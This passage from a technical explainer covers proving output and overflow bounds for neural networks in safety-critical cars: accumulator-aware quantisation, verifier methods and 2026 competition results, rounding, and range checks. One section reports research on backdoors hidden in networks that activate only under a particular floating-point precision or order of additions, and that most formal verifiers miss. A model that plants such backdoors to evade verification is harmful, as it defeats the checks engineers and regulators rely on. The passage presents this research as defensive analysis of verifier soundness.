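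Sharmin and colleagues also describe a weakness in PyTorch's cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and cannot mathematically exceed 1. PyTorch replaces very small vector lengths with 10⁻⁸ to avoid dividing by zero, and in their example this changes the result from 0.91 to 0.84. Other researchers had earlier reported a result above 1. A library function can therefore return values outside the range of the formula it implements. A fuzzer can reveal such errors but cannot show that none remain.

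### Overflow in a quantised network

A quantised network stores its weights and internal values as small integers, often of 8 bits, because integer arithmetic needs fewer computing resources. A scale factor relates each integer to the real number it represents. To calculate a weighted sum, the processor multiplies each input by its weight and adds the product to a running total in a register called the accumulator, which is usually 32 bits wide. *A2Q* (Colbert, Pappalardo and Petri-Koenig, 2023) cites work in which 16-bit accumulators made processing up to twice as fast.

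A signed 16-bit accumulator can hold values from -32,768 to 32,767, the same range as the integer that was too small on Ariane 5. But an accumulator normally wraps around without raising an exception, so 32,767 + 1 gives -32,768, and the calculation continues with a strong negative signal in place of a strong positive one.

Some processors instead clamp the total at the limit after every addition, so the result depends on the order of the terms. Adding 30,000, 10,000 and -10,000 in that order gives 22,767, because the total stops at 32,767 before the last step. Swapping the last two terms gives the correct 30,000.

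A2Q, short for accumulator-aware quantisation, excludes overflow for every possible input. Let the inputs *xᵢ* lie between 0 and *X*, and let *wᵢ* be the integer weights. The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, so

|Σ *xᵢwᵢ*| ≤ Σ *xᵢ*|*wᵢ*| ≤ *X* · Σ|*wᵢ*|

Running totals obey the same limit, because each further term can only increase the middle expression. A signed accumulator of *P* bits can hold values up to 2^(*P*-1) - 1, so overflow is impossible if

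*X* · Σ|*wᵢ*| ≤ 2^(*P*-1) - 1

For inputs from 0 to 255 and a 16-bit accumulator, the absolute values of the weights can sum to at most 32,767/255, or 128 if the weights are integers. With 128 weights of 1, the total is at most 128 × 255 = 32,640, which fits in the accumulator. With 129, it can reach 32,895, which wraps around to -32,641. The formula that Colbert and colleagues use rounds 255 up to 256 for simplicity, so it permits a sum of only 127. If the calculation also adds a constant to a total that can reach 32,640, the constant can be at most 127.

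Knowing the weights makes a large difference to how wide the accumulator must be. An engineer who knows only that there are 128 weights of 8 bits must assume that each could have a magnitude as large as 128, and the accumulator would then need 23 bits.

Colbert and colleagues enforce the limit during training. They represent each set of weights as a direction and a total size, cap the total size, and round every weight towards zero so that rounding cannot push the total over the cap. On two image classifiers and two networks that enlarge images, most models lost less than 1% of their performance with 16-bit accumulators. Each bit removed from the accumulator roughly halves the cap, and most weights become zero when the accumulator has few bits.

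*A2Q+* (Colbert, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up paper, relaxes the limit for weights that add up to zero. The positive and negative weights then each make up half of the total absolute weight. The weighted sum is highest when every input with a positive weight is 255 and the others are 0, and lowest when every input with a negative weight is 255 and the others are 0. In the 16-bit example, 128 weights of +1 and 128 of -1 keep the sum between -32,640 and 32,640, so the permitted total absolute weight doubles to 256. With this method, ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, kept 95% of its baseline accuracy with 12-bit accumulators.

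Other tools choose the accumulator to suit the network. *SIRA* (2025) calculates the range of each sum and then the number of bits it needs, which is 16 for a maximum of 32,640 and 17 for 32,895. *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization* (2026) applies the limit on absolute weights to hardware whose accumulators lose their highest bits.

### Ranges calibrated on sample data

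Quantisation also needs a scale for the values that pass between layers, and engineers often choose it from sample data. Suppose they run the stop-sign detector on 1,000 daytime images and the largest value after the first layer is 6.0, so they let the integer 255 represent 6.0. Later, low sun on a wet road produces a value of 9.0. The quantiser caps it at 255, and the next layer receives 6.0.

The integer lies between 0 and 255 for every image, because the quantiser cuts off anything larger. This is easy to confuse with the claim that the quantiser cuts nothing off, which is true only for inputs like the sample and is subject to all the difficulties of evidence from past data. The accumulator bound depends only on the integer's range, so a badly calibrated scale can make the detector less accurate but cannot make the accumulator overflow.

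Some methods choose the accumulator's width from sample data. If the largest total in the sample is 20,000, a signed 16-bit accumulator looks sufficient, but an unusual image may produce 33,000 and overflow it. Colbert and colleagues object that reducing the overflow rate measured on training data cannot guarantee that overflow never happens. In *A2Q+* they add that such estimates require knowledge of the inputs that is often unavailable in practice, and that relying on it can introduce vulnerabilities.

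### Why the accumulator argument works

The data type enforces the input range. An unsigned 8-bit integer cannot exceed 255, even with a damaged camera, a new kind of road or an attacker, so the input premise needs no evidence about the world. The range of Ariane 5's horizontal bias, by contrast, depended on the rocket's trajectory.

The weights do not change after training, so anyone can add up their absolute values. Integer addition is exact as long as the total fits in the accumulator. The detector's first layer might calculate each sum from a 3 by 3 patch of pixels in three colours, which takes 27 weights. If the absolute values of these weights total no more than 128, a 16-bit accumulator is large enough for every image the camera can deliver, including coloured static.

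The result covers only these sums. *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026) notes that A2Q mainly addresses accumulators, and instead studies overflow in the values passed between layers. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) proves that one part of a Transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can run in integer arithmetic without overflow, and states that softmax, normalisation and matrix products each need their own range proof.

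The argument also depends on the data type staying the same. If the manufacturer fits a camera with 10-bit pixels and the software stores them in a wider type, the largest input rises from 255 to 1,023, and the permitted sum of absolute weights falls from 128 to 32. The old weights may then cause an overflow. A build script can recalculate the limit for every layer from the type declaration and reject any release whose weights exceed it.

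## Proving an output bound, and whether the proof covers the running program

A sigmoid keeps the brake command between 0 and 1, but many safety arguments need a tighter bound in particular situations. For example, an engineer may want the command to be at least 0.8 whenever the gap is under 10 metres and the closing speed is over 10 metres per second. No choice of final layer guarantees this bound, which depends on all the weights, so the engineer has to prove it for the trained network.

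The field that produces such proofs is neural network verification. It states the problem in the same form as the output premise. Given a network *f*, an input region *D* and a set of acceptable outputs *R*, show that

for every *x* in *D*, *f*(*x*) lies in *R*

Six 32-bit readings have about 6 × 10⁵⁷ possible combinations, far too many to test. A verifier is a program that instead tries to prove that every input in *D* gives an output in *R*. It returns a proof, a counterexample (an input in *D* whose output lies outside *R*) or, if it runs out of time or its method can't settle the question, "unknown".

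### An interval bound worked by hand

Take a tiny network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1:

*y* = ReLU(*a* - *b*) + ReLU(*b* - *a*)

Interval bound propagation applies the same interval arithmetic as the bug-finding tool DEBAR.

1. The difference *a* - *b* lies between 0 - 1 = -1 and 1 - 0 = 1, and so does *b* - *a*.
2. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, so each ReLU returns a value between 0 and 1.
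3. The sum *y* therefore lies between 0 and 2.

The bound of 2 is correct but loose. To reach it, *a* would have to exceed *b* by 1 while *b* exceeded *a* by 1, which is impossible. Interval arithmetic still gives 2 because it bounds the two ReLUs separately.

Splitting the problem into two cases removes the slack. If *a* ≥ *b*, the second ReLU returns 0 and *y* = *a* - *b*. If *a* < *b*, the first ReLU returns 0 and *y* = *b* - *a*. Both differences are at most 1 in this region, and *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 give exactly 1, so no tighter bound exists.

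The proof covers only inputs inside the region. For an input outside it, such as *a* = 3 and *b* = 0, the network returns 3 without raising an exception. The argument for removing the check on *y* therefore still depends on the assumption that inputs stay inside the region.

### Linear bounds and case splits

Most current verifiers use straight lines in place of plain intervals. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, explain the method, called CROWN. For *z* between -1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) never rises above the line (*z* + 1)/2, which joins its values at the two ends. Applying this to both ReLUs in the example gives

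*y* ≤ (*a* - *b* + 1)/2 + (*b* - *a* + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, and the verifier obtains the exact maximum without splitting. Any line α*z* with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on a ReLU, and a refinement called α-CROWN searches for the α values that give the best bound on the output. If both ReLUs use the same α, the inputs cancel again and *y* ≥ 0. With α = 1 for the first and α = 0 for the second, the bound is only *y* ≥ *a* - *b*, and *a* - *b* can be as low as -1.

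Lines are not always enough. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, build difficult test networks from pairs of ReLUs that share an input. A simple pair of this kind, with *s* between -1 and 1, is

*d* = ReLU(*s* + 0.5) - ReLU(*s*)

Since *s* + 0.5 is larger than *s*, *d* is never negative. Interval bounds give only *d* ≥ -1. Linear bounds give *d* ≥ α(*s* + 0.5) - (*s* + 1)/2, and the best choice, α = 1/2, gives *d* ≥ -0.25. A verifier using these bounds cannot prove *d* ≥ 0 without splitting the range of *s*. Splitting at *s* = 0 is enough, because *d* is exactly 0.5 when *s* ≥ 0, and when *s* < 0 the second ReLU returns 0 and the first cannot be negative.

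A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. Methods that only compute bounds are incomplete, so a failed proof does not mean the property is false. Branch-and-bound makes them complete. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the verifier first computes bounds for the whole region. If these bounds don't settle whether the property holds, it picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, splits the problem into those two cases, and computes tighter bounds for each. It drops a case once the bounds settle it and splits the others again.

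A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers usually settle most of them in large groups, but no known method is fast for every network, because the general problem is NP-complete. The choice of which ReLU to split makes a large difference. Davis and colleagues' method tries splits two levels deep before committing to one, and it solved up to 57% more test problems than existing rules. A complete verifier can still run out of time, leaving the engineer with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

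### ACAS Xu, from days to seconds

Researchers have used ACAS Xu, a set of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, as a standard test since 2017. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It takes five numbers describing the aircraft and returns a score for each of five possible turn advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The networks suit verification because an engineer can write an input region as five pairs of limits and a requirement as a few inequalities between the scores.

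The original work defined ten properties. Its proofs took between seconds and days, and some attempts never finished, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The competition checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems. In 2026 it allowed 116 seconds per problem. Three verifiers solved all 186, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. One of the three, PyRAT, proved each of the first 45 in under three seconds.

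The results also show how much case splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but does not split cases, completed 54 of the 139 proofs.

### What verifiers can prove in 2026

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%). Vibecheck came second with 3,108, although its developers had the AI model Claude write it in two months. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on seven of the benchmarks, with time limits averaged over the problems in each.

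| Task | Numbers in the input | Average time limit | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advisories (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 2 minutes | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 400 to 800 | 6 minutes | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small object detector (YOLO) | 8,112 | 5 minutes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
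| Classifiers trained for provable robustness | 3,072 or more | 6 minutes | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 2,700 to 12,288 | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, but its 18 problems allow only small changes to a given photograph, in some cases to a single pixel. Within such a small region, bounds can show that many of the ReLUs are always on or always off, so they don't need to be split into cases. The vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, yet 77 of their 200 problems remained unsolved. They contain softmax and other operations that are harder to bound with linear functions than ReLU.

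In most image problems, the property to prove is local robustness, which means the classification stays the same for every small change to one photograph. Other benchmarks have requirements closer to an output premise. Some properties require the predicted life of the aircraft part to lie in a stated range whenever the sensor readings lie in theirs. Others require monotonicity, meaning the prediction moves only in the expected direction as certain readings change.

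The brake network is easier to verify than most of these. It has six inputs and few ReLUs, and a requirement such as "at least 0.8 when the gap is short and closing fast" can be written as a box of input readings and one inequality on the output. A verifier would probably settle it quickly. If it found a counterexample, the engineers would have a set of six readings for which the car brakes too little, which they could examine or add to the training data.

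The YOLO benchmark is the closest match to the stop-sign detector. It replaces most of a standard object detector with a much smaller network and uses images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property holds if, for every small change to a given image, at least one predicted box still identifies the object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 images. It did worse on German traffic-sign classifiers that use weights of +1 and -1 to save computing power. The problems let every colour value change by between 1 and 15 steps out of 255. No verifier in the competition proved any of the 45 problems, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36.

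Each of these proofs covers a huge number of images but only a tiny part of what a camera can record. If every colour value in a 32 by 32 pixel image can change by at most one step, the region contains 3³⁰⁷² images, more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵. The next frame from the car's camera will almost certainly lie outside the region around every test photograph, because a slightly different viewing angle changes many pixels by more than one step. Engineers cannot write down the set of all images of stop signs, so the proofs cannot serve as an output premise for the detector's whole domain. Engineers can still use the proofs to measure the share of test images around which the detector provably keeps its answer.

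Training for provable robustness raises that share but lowers accuracy. One of the competition's classifiers, trained to withstand changes of 2 steps in 255, labelled 83.5% of unaltered test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved 66.0% to be robust as well. For another with the same design, trained for changes of 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

### Inputs without fixed limits

Engineers often model sensor noise as a Gaussian, or bell curve, which gives every value some probability, however small, so a proof that covers only a finite range of inputs leaves some possible inputs out. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, therefore compute limits on the probability that the output is safe.

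One method divides the inputs into boxes and uses CROWN to sort them into safe, unsafe and undecided. It keeps splitting the undecided box with the highest probability until the total probability of the undecided boxes is small enough. If the safe boxes have a total probability of 0.97 and the unsafe ones 0.01, the probability of a safe output lies between 0.97 and 0.99.

This combines the input and output premises into one statement about probability, which depends on the readings following a bell curve. If a loose connector makes extreme readings a hundred times as common as the curve predicts, the limits no longer hold.

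### Proving that a controlled system stays in a region

The proofs described so far take the region *D* as given and rely on other evidence for the input premise. A proof can supply part of that evidence for a controller such as the brake network, because the controller's commands influence its next inputs.

Control engineers look for a forward-invariant set, a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, combine the controller and a model of the machine it controls into a single function *S*, which takes the current state and returns the state one control step later. A verifier then tries to prove, for a box of states *X*, that

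for every *x* in *X*, *S*(*x*) lies in *X*

If this is true and the system starts in *X*, the next state is in *X*, and so is every state after it. If *X* also contains no unsafe state, the system stays safe.

As an invented example, suppose the car should keep 50 metres behind the vehicle ahead, and *e* is the deviation from that distance in metres. With the network in control, each step changes *e* to 0.8*e* + *w*, where *w* is the other driver's effect, at most 1 metre in either direction. If *e* is between -5 and 5, the next deviation is at most 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5 metres in size, so a gap that starts between 45 and 55 metres stays in that range. A range of -3 to 3 would not work, because the next deviation could reach 0.8 × 3 + 1 = 3.4 metres. With the wider range proved, the engineers need their other output bounds only for gaps between 45 and 55 metres, instead of 0 to 200.

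The proof replaces one assumption about inputs with several that may be easier to support. The car must start in the set, the model of its motion must be accurate, the sensors must report the true state, and the other driver must not change the gap by more than a metre per step. If a third car cuts in 20 metres ahead, *w* is -30 and the guarantee no longer holds. The basic step also covers only the moments when the controller acts, so engineers need another argument for the time in between.

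For most neural controllers, a box in the original coordinates is not invariant, yet α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input regions. Song and colleagues therefore train a second, invertible network that translates states into new coordinates and back. They adjust it until a chosen box in the new coordinates seems to be invariant, then use α,β-CROWN to try to prove that it is. In the original coordinates, the box becomes a curved region. The method found invariant sets for all 45 systems they tried. A baseline found none, but the comparison is weak evidence because they adapted the baseline from work on a related but different problem. Their method leaves the controller unchanged, which suits a regulator who has to assess a supplier's finished product.

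An invariance proof is only as reliable as its model of the machine. One benchmark in the 2026 competition tests whether a neural controller keeps a small drone stable, and α,β-CROWN solved all 80 of its problems, 68 of them with a proof. The drone in these problems is also modeled by a neural network, trained to approximate the equations of motion. To apply the proofs to a real drone, somebody would have to bound the difference between that network and the aircraft, and include it in the proof as a disturbance like *w*.

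### Learned database indexes

If the set of inputs is finite and known, a team can check every input. For example, a database index finds a record's position from its key, such as a customer number. A learned index uses a model to predict that position in a sorted list, then searches near the prediction. The team can run the model on every stored key and record the largest error. If the largest error is 20 positions, searching 20 positions in each direction will find every stored key.

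Unlike most proofs, this check uses the real program, so it supports the implementation premise as well as the output premise, as long as the program always gives the same answer for the same key. The team has to repeat the check whenever the stored keys change.

The bound may fail for keys that are not in the database. Suppose the keys are 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 10,000, in positions 1 to 1,000. A model could predict all of these positions exactly and still predict position 700 for key 25. A request for key 25 would still get the right answer, "not found". But a request for all keys from 25 upwards must start at key 30, in position 3, which a search around position 700 would miss.

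A verifier can close this gap by covering whole intervals of keys. The competition's specifications for learned indexes require every input in one interval to produce an output in another. They belong to a benchmark of problems from computer systems, and α,β-CROWN proved all 194. Another solution is to prove that the prediction never falls as the key rises. The prediction for a missing key then lies between those for its two neighbours, and the largest error grows by at most one position.

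Learned indexes usually consist of many small networks, and the first one chooses which of the others to use. Verifiers could not easily handle that choice, so the benchmark uses a single larger network instead. A company that runs the usual kind of index could not rely on proofs about the benchmark's network, because its own model is different.

### The order of additions

Even a proof about the right model normally treats it as a formula over exact real numbers. The program in the car rounds after almost every step. Near 100 million, the numbers that a 32-bit floating-point format can hold are 8 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing:

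(10⁸ + 1) - 10⁸ = 0

(10⁸ - 10⁸) + 1 = 1

In exact arithmetic both lines equal 1. The order of additions matters because a network's computation consists largely of long sums, and a graphics processor divides each sum among many parallel units. The order can therefore depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the program handles at once. On some systems it varies from one run to the next.

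LeCates and Wu write that Luna's guarantees hold "modulo floating-point rounding", and that leading existing tools also compute their bounds in floating-point arithmetic. Some verifiers control their own rounding errors, for example by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Their results are then correct for the exact formula, but not necessarily for the program.

### Networks that change their behaviour in deployment

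Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, set out to show that an attacker can make this gap as wide as they like. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output, and practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed program might produce.

Researchers started with a network that recognises handwritten digits with 98.11% accuracy. They added a small "detector", a sum whose result depends on how the computer calculates it, and a backdoor that makes the network misclassify almost everything when the detector responds. One detector computes 2²⁴ + 1 - 2²⁴, which gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. With this detector, the same weights give 98.11% accuracy at one precision and 0.11% at the other.

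The outputs of three more networks depend on the order of the additions. The hardest to detect, Order3, adds 512 ones, then adds a very large number and subtracts it again. In that order, the result is 512. If the large number comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0.

Szász and colleagues ran the three networks in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one or ten images. Order1's backdoor was activated in five of them. With PyTorch on a GPU, for instance, its accuracy was 98.11% in batches of ten and 0.11% in batches of one. Order2's backdoor was activated in one environment and Order3's in none, although some order would activate it.

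They then used eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, to check the networks on 100 images. A practically sound verifier should have certified none of the images. All the verifiers detected the backdoor in Order1, but only four detected the one in Order2. Szász and colleagues attribute those four detections to luck, for example because the verifiers used wider intervals. Every verifier missed the backdoor in Order3 and the one that depends on precision.

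More exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because it would bring the verifier closer to the mathematical formula rather than to the running program. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds cover the deployed output if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of additions as the program. If the order is unknown or varies, no such guarantee exists in general. They do not offer a verifier that solves the problem, and they expect any solution to need strong assumptions about the deployment environment.

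### Rounding without an adversary

A car maker that trains its own brake network has no attacker planting detectors in it. Whether rounding still matters depends on the size of the numbers. For a sum of *n* terms in 32-bit arithmetic, in any order, the rounding error is at most about

(*n* - 1) × 2⁻²⁴ × (the total of the terms' absolute values)

In the brake network, each first-layer sum has six terms whose absolute values total at most 2,000. The rounding error, including that from the six products, stays below 0.001. For the detector 2²⁴ + 1 - 2²⁴, the same formula allows an error of 4, which is more than the correct result of 1. The detector works by subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers, and normal training is unlikely to produce such a subtraction.

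The engineers can therefore calculate how much rounding error could reach the output and leave a margin for it. They have to do this for their own weights, since later layers can enlarge the error. If the program's command can differ from the exact one by at most 0.01, a proof that the exact command is at least 0.81 guarantees at least 0.80 in the car. The sigmoid's range of 0 to 1 needs no margin. A team that buys a trained network from a supplier has more reason to worry, and should at least test it with the product's hardware, library and batch size.

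The order of addition doesn't affect an integer sum if the accumulator is wide enough. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions as scaled integers, as a possible way to get practically sound proofs.

Properties that leave no room for a margin can fail through rounding alone, without any attacker. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the function *x*/(|*x*| + 1), which some designers use in place of a sigmoid. In exact arithmetic, its output never falls as *x* rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, it returns 0.9375 for *x* = 15 and about 0.93749994 for a slightly larger *x*. This drop of 0.00000006 would make no difference to a brake command, but a proof that the output never falls would not hold for the program. A learned index whose error bound relies on that property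 would need to search some extra positions.

The 2026 competition faced the same problem when judging counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted inputs slightly outside the stated region, so one verifier could prove a property and another refute it, both correctly under the rules. The organisers now require the input to lie exactly in the region and recompute the output with a fixed version of one software library. If the output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points but does not count against a verifier that proved the property.

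On a benchmark of 50 adaptive cruise control problems, α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 34 and PyRAT reported counterexamples for 17. These add up to 51, so the two verifiers contradicted each other on at least one problem, and both received full points for every answer. A safety case that relies on a property this close to its limit is weak whichever verifier the team uses.

### Verifying the code itself

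Verifying the program instead of the formula supports the implementation premise more directly. General-purpose software verifiers already do this for C programs, accounting for rounding and number formats. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 small C programs with known answers. The programs ranged from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

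On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs, gave a wrong one for 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest, so about one in five of their answers was wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Many lacked support for standard math library functions such as tanh, but supplying the code for those functions barely helped.

Manino and colleagues ran the tools with settings from a 2024 competition, and they report that most tools improved sharply after the release of an earlier version of the test set. Verifying the code of a six-input brake network layer by layer may soon be practical. For an image network, a team currently has to either prove the bound for the formula, with a margin for rounding, or test the program.

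### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier is also a program and can have faults. Ladner and colleagues list incorrect results for eight of the 13 tools in the main track of the 2026 competition. Agate had 955, mostly because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. These counts combine false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples. The difference matters to a safety case because an invalid counterexample wastes an engineer's time, while a false proof may lead the team to remove a check that the system needs.

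False proofs are also harder to notice, because the competition treats a proof as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN, and received full points. This could be a real advance, but the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

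Researchers therefore build problems with known answers. One set, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that the usual search methods are unlikely to find. Every problem in its 2025 version had a counterexample, so any reported proof probably meant a bug, as *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) points out. Troxell and colleagues instead built networks that are robust by construction, such as those with paired ReLUs. Their tests exposed a programming error and several problems with numerical tolerances in popular verifiers.

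Running a second verifier helps only if it is different enough from the first. LeCates and Wu note that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both compute their bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA, so an error in that library could lead both to produce the same false proof. A better safeguard would be for the verifier to write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check every step, as Rocq did for the 123 software libraries. The competition's organisers list this as a long-term goal but do not yet require it.

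## Outputs that are within range and still wrong

A proof that the brake command lies between 0 and 1 does not establish the tolerance premise, which requires the car to remain safe for every value in that range. A command of 0 is dangerous 15 metres behind a stationary lorry, and a command of 1 is dangerous on an open motorway with another car close behind.

The range excludes malformed commands such as 7, -3 or NaN, which the brake hardware might respond to unpredictably, but it excludes little else. A network that output 0 for every input would satisfy the bound and never brake. Cloudflare's zero bot scores were also ordinary numbers, but some customers' rules would have treated them as a sign of a bot.

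### Ranges in which every value is safe

A safety argument can rest on the bound alone if the range is narrow enough. Suppose a conventional controller calculates the brake command, where 1 is full braking, and the network only adds a correction between -0.02 and 0.02. If full braking slows the car at 8 m/s², the correction changes the deceleration by at most 0.16 m/s². A car braking from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² stops in 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. With the worst correction, it brakes at 4.84 m/s² and needs 41.3 metres. If the conventional controller always leaves a reserve of 3 metres, no correction in the range can cause a collision from this speed.

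From 40 metres per second, the same correction adds 5.3 metres, which is more than the reserve, so the engineers have to do the calculation for the highest speed. They also have to make sure corrections do not accumulate. If the program added a new correction to the previous total ten times a second, the total could reach 1 in five seconds.

### Limits that depend on speed

For most commands, the safe range depends on the situation. A car needs large steering angles for parking, but the same angles would make it skid on a motorway. If the front wheels turn by an angle δ, the sideways acceleration is roughly

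*a* = *v*² tan δ / *L*

where *v* is the speed and *L* the distance between the axles. For *L* = 2.7 metres and a maximum sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², tan δ can be at most 8.1/*v*².

| Speed | Largest steering angle |
|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 18.0° |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 4.6° |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 1.2° |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 0.5° |

A designer can build this limit in by having the network output a number between -1 and 1 and multiplying it by the largest angle allowed at the current speed. The limit then depends on the speed measurement. If the sensor reports 10 m/s when the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the program allows 4.6 degrees. At the car's true speed, that angle produces 12 m/s², which is four times the intended maximum and more than ordinary tyres can deliver.

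The limit also only prevents the car from steering too much. A steering angle of 0 is within the limit at every speed, but in a bend it takes the car straight off the road.

The brake command needs a lower limit for the same reason. A car moving at speed *v* towards a stopped car *x* metres ahead has to brake at *v*²/(2*x*) or more to avoid hitting it. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes an automated car with a top speed of 11.11 metres per second (40 km/h) and emergency braking of 2.86 m/s². At top speed and 30 metres from the stopped car, it must brake at 2.06 m/s², or 72% of its maximum. At 21.6 metres it needs the full 2.86 m/s², and any closer it can't stop in time.

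A guard can enforce this limit, and a verifier could try to prove that a small network stays within it. Either way, the limit depends on an accurate value of *x*, and the formula has no value for *x* if the perception system has not detected the stopped car.

### What a range check still detects

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, lists range checks among its methods for detecting errors in running software. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) examined whether each of the standard's software requirements still works for machine learning. They concluded that learned components do not affect range checks of input and output data. But plausibility checks and external monitors require a specification of correct behaviour, and many learned components have only a partial one.

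Salay and Czarnecki give the example of a pedestrian detector. Nobody can write complete rules for recognising a pedestrian, but a partial rule such as "less than 8 feet tall" is possible. A monitor with this rule can reject a detection of a pedestrian 10 feet tall, but it cannot detect that a child has been missed. By their scoring, about half of the standard's verification and testing methods no longer apply without any specification, even when people can understand how the model works.

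Their conclusion is right about how range checks work. The check compares a number with two limits, regardless of whether a programmer or a training procedure determined how the component calculates that number. Range checks can be particularly useful inside a neural network. If a hardware fault flips the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit 0.5, the value becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸, far outside anything the network normally computes. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports that bounds on internal values detected more than 99% of the faults that would otherwise have silently changed the result.

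A range check detects a smaller share of the errors that matter in a trained network than in hand-written code. In hand-written code, an overflow or a mix-up of units often produces an absurd value. A trained network's typical error is a plausible value at the wrong time, such as a brake command of 0.1 when 0.9 was needed. If the network ends in a sigmoid, a range check on its output can catch only NaN, because the sigmoid maps even 10³⁸ to a number between 0 and 1. A stop-sign detector that misses a sign returns an empty list, which is a valid output on most stretches of road. A safety case can therefore keep the range check but should not assume that it is as effective as in conventional software.

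### Error bounds and error rates

Many receivers can tolerate a wrong value if the error is small. If a car's distance estimate is never more than 2 metres off, the car can treat an estimate of 30 metres as 28 and brake safely. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses bounds of this kind, called perception contracts, to correct a perception module's output so that the controller keeps the car in its safe region. But learned perception modules come without error specifications, and they make larger errors in rain and fog.

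Developers of detectors more often state how frequently errors may occur. Hawkins derives three such requirements for the stop-sign detector in the BSI guide:

- The detector must correctly detect stop signs on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames in which there is one within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must not report one, with a probability above 99% per frame.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

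The figures come from an analysis of the whole vehicle, starting with how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. The analysis also covers the camera's frame rate, the number of detections the decision software needs, and the distance the car needs to stop comfortably. False detections matter too, because a car that stops for no reason may cause a rear-end collision. At 10 frames a second, a false detection in 1% of frames means 360 an hour, so the decision software cannot act on a single frame.

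A program can't check these requirements from the output alone. To check whether a sign's estimated position is within 1.2 metres of the truth, it would need the true position, whereas it can check an output range, such as 0 to 1 for a confidence score, from the score itself. Developers can measure position errors on labelled test images, but the resulting error rate applies only to conditions like those in the test.

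Hawkins combines the three requirements into one score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. This score depends on how much the predicted box around a sign overlaps the true one, so the team has to show that the required overlap also guarantees the 1.2 metres.

In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) report that one of their runway detectors scored 96.9% by the usual measure. But the next program in the landing system needs a box that contains the whole runway so that it can find the corners. When they counted only boxes that met this requirement, the score fell to 0.8%.

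### Misses in successive frames

A car approaching a stop sign at 20 metres per second takes 4 seconds to cover the last 80 metres, which gives it 40 frames at 10 frames a second. Suppose detector A misses every sign in a random 5% of frames. The probability that it misses a sign in all 40 is 0.05⁴⁰, or about 10⁻⁵². Detector B finds 95% of signs in every frame but never finds the other 5%, perhaps because they are faded or partly covered, so it misses one sign in 20 in all 40 frames.

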